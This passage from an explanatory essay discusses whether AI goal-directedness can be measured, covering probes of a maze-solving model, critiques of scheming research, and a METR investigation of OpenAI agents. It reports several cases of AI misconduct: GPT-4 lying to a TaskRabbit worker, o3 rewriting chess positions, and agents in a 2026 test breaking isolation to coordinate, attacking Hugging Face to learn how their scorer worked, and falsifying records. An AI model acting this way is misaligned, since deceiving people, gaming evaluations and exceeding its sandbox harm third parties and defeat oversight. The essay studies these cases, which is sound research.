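They then trained a small network to predict what was in each square of the grid from the numbers in one of the model's middle layers. Its predictions were right about 70 to 75 per cent of the time. On average, it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but its predictions of walls were imprecise.

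They used this decoded map to check whether the model's mistakes made sense given what it seemed to believe, as the walk north for bread did. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Some of these would be right by luck. On an open grid, any single move brings the model closer to about half of the squares, so about half of its mistakes would be right on a map with the goal in a random place. The figure was 88 per cent on grids with few walls, well above the half expected by luck, and 37 per cent in the densest mazes.

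If the decoded map were what guided the model, its moves should fit the map at least as well as they fit the real grid. Mostly they didn't:

| Grid | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% |
| 11 by 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% |

Arghal and colleagues explain that the decoded map gives one position for the goal, but the model may represent its location only roughly. When they allowed several likely positions, the moves fitted the map better than they fitted the real grid. However, the more positions an observer allows, the more moves will suit at least one of them.

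An inner representation of a goal also has to help cause the behaviour. To test this, the researchers replaced some of the numbers inside the model with numbers from a grid where the goal was somewhere else. Changing one layer at the places where they had read the map had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced the numbers in every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model answered. The map is therefore evidence that the model keeps track of the goal, but nobody has shown that the model uses the part researchers can read to choose its moves. Jenner and colleagues found stronger evidence of causation in Leela, where disturbing the numbers for one square changed the move.

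A second decoder could partly predict the model's moves in advance. After the model had finished its written reasoning, the decoder predicted its next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. It got all of the next five moves right only about 7 per cent of the time at best, against about 0.1 per cent for guessing.

### Can goal-directedness be measured objectively?

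Rajcic and Søgaard hold that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score only shows how well some formal model fits the system. The experiment with 1,000 networks is the weakest part of their case, but their position doesn't depend on it.

One of their reasons is that a goal can always be more specific. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger, and a tennis player may want to win or to win by a wide margin. Each added detail makes a different goal, and most tests don't distinguish between these goals. A system also doesn't need a complete internal representation of its goal. The mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow, and an astronaut can fly to Venus while thinking of it only as the Evening Star.

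They also object that the usual measures assume a single agent in a world that doesn't respond to it. Suppose two mice are after the same cheese and one walks away. It may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To score its behaviour, an observer has to decide what the first mouse expects the second to do, which depends on what the second expects the first to do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

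These difficulties are real, but "not objective" is too strong a conclusion. A car's fuel consumption depends on the speed and road that testers choose, but two laboratories that make the same choices will get about the same figure, and it will be useful to people who drive on similar roads. Similarly, anyone can repeat the block experiments with the same prompts and check the scores. Rajcic and Søgaard do establish that a score applies only to a goal as somebody described it, in the setting that somebody chose. They also say that such measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

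They would rather put many agents into a realistic simulation and watch what the agents do. This would help with the two mice, since an observer could see whether the first one doubles back. But they list persistence among the things to look for, and an observer looking for it still has to say what the agent is persisting towards.

### The lesson of ape language

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute worry more about how people interpret AI behaviour than about the mathematics. Their paper *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares claims that AI systems are "scheming" with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Scheming here means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the systems' makers don't want.

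The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", which her trainers took as a new phrase. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results with his own chimpanzee, Nim, but he recorded every session and counted the signs. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", 16 signs long, was a jumble of requests for an orange. He might have learned only that making a lot of signs brings food. After Terrace published his results, funding for such research disappeared.

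Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in work on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes. In one well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind. People who retell the story usually leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and used the site on GPT-4's behalf.

Another problem is that some studies lack a proper comparison. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. They presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but the result is equally consistent with models simply following instructions. Other studies give a model two conflicting aims, such as finishing some problems and allowing itself to be shut down, and treat it as alarming when the model sometimes chooses to finish the problems. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same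 kind of conflict in a harmless setting, where the model is told to recommend one dessert but given background information that another is better. If the model wavers just as much over desserts, its wavering over shutdown is not evidence of self-preservation.

They also object to words like "pretend" and "willing", because a model can play many parts, and an actor who plays a gangster isn't willing to break anybody's legs. The comparison is fair about what the model wants, but less reassuring about what it will do. Unlike an actor firing blanks, an agent that plays a gangster with access to a real command line gives commands that take effect.

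The critics do accept that OpenAI's o3 often cheated in a study of models playing chess against Stockfish, since it tried to rewrite the position in 74 per cent of games. But they object that the study also counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the engine, when those may just be bad moves. Many of their criticisms concern scenarios that researchers wrote to see misbehaviour. A year later, some agents misbehaved on a large scale in a test that nobody had designed to produce misbehaviour.

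### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks. It meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the records over six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

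METR concluded that the agents seemed to be attacking mainly to learn how the automated scorer for their tasks worked, not to steal the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible because of an error in the test, and they were looking for some way to pass anyway. They could soon produce the answers the tasks asked for, but they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that hadn't found its answer in the intended way. Knowing how the scorer worked might have helped them get past that check, which stolen answers couldn't do.

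As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never included the check, so the agents could have passed by handing in their answers. Since nothing outside them prevented this, the unless-prevented reading implies that they didn't want to pass. That is plainly wrong, because they spent days looking for a way to pass. Stalnaker's account fits the case better because it is based on what their actions would have achieved if their beliefs had been true.

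The evidence consists of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another, and about 1,300 records of single agents' actions and written reasoning. This is substantial evidence, but it has three weaknesses. Agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the records that METR evaluated. People could not read all the material, so the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Researchers also disagree about how closely a model's written reasoning matches whatever produces its actions.

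The messages are in one respect better evidence than the reasoning, because sending a message is behaviour. An agent that asks the others what they know about the scorer is taking a step towards finding out, whether or not any private reasoning lies behind the request. Other agents acted on these messages, whereas Washoe's trainers had to decide what "water bird" meant.

Someone could test the motive more directly by repeating the cybersecurity test in a sealed environment and credibly telling half of the agents that the scorer checks only the answer. If METR is right, those agents should submit their answers and stop investigating the scorer. If they keep investigating it, they have some other goal or a habit of investigating.

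Even if the motive is right, it can't explain everything the agents did. They presumably wanted to understand the scorer in order to pass, just as galactose is a means to energy for the bacterium. But some agents also took part in experiments that risked their own chance of passing to get information for the others. Some of these believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose, but that doesn't explain why they helped. "Each agent wanted to pass its own task" therefore predicts the search for a trick better than it predicts the cooperation.

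The case also bears on the dispute between Soares and Christiano. The agents' apparent aim came from the tasks OpenAI had given them, and with different tasks they would presumably have tried to pass those. To that extent Christiano's point holds, because the user could choose the goal. But a user who can change an agent's goal with a sentence may still have no control over what the agent does to reach it. Nobody had asked for an attack on another company. Agents that joined in often recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious. The agents tried to overcome obstacles far beyond the software they had been told to work on, whereas a chess engine only computes moves on the board.
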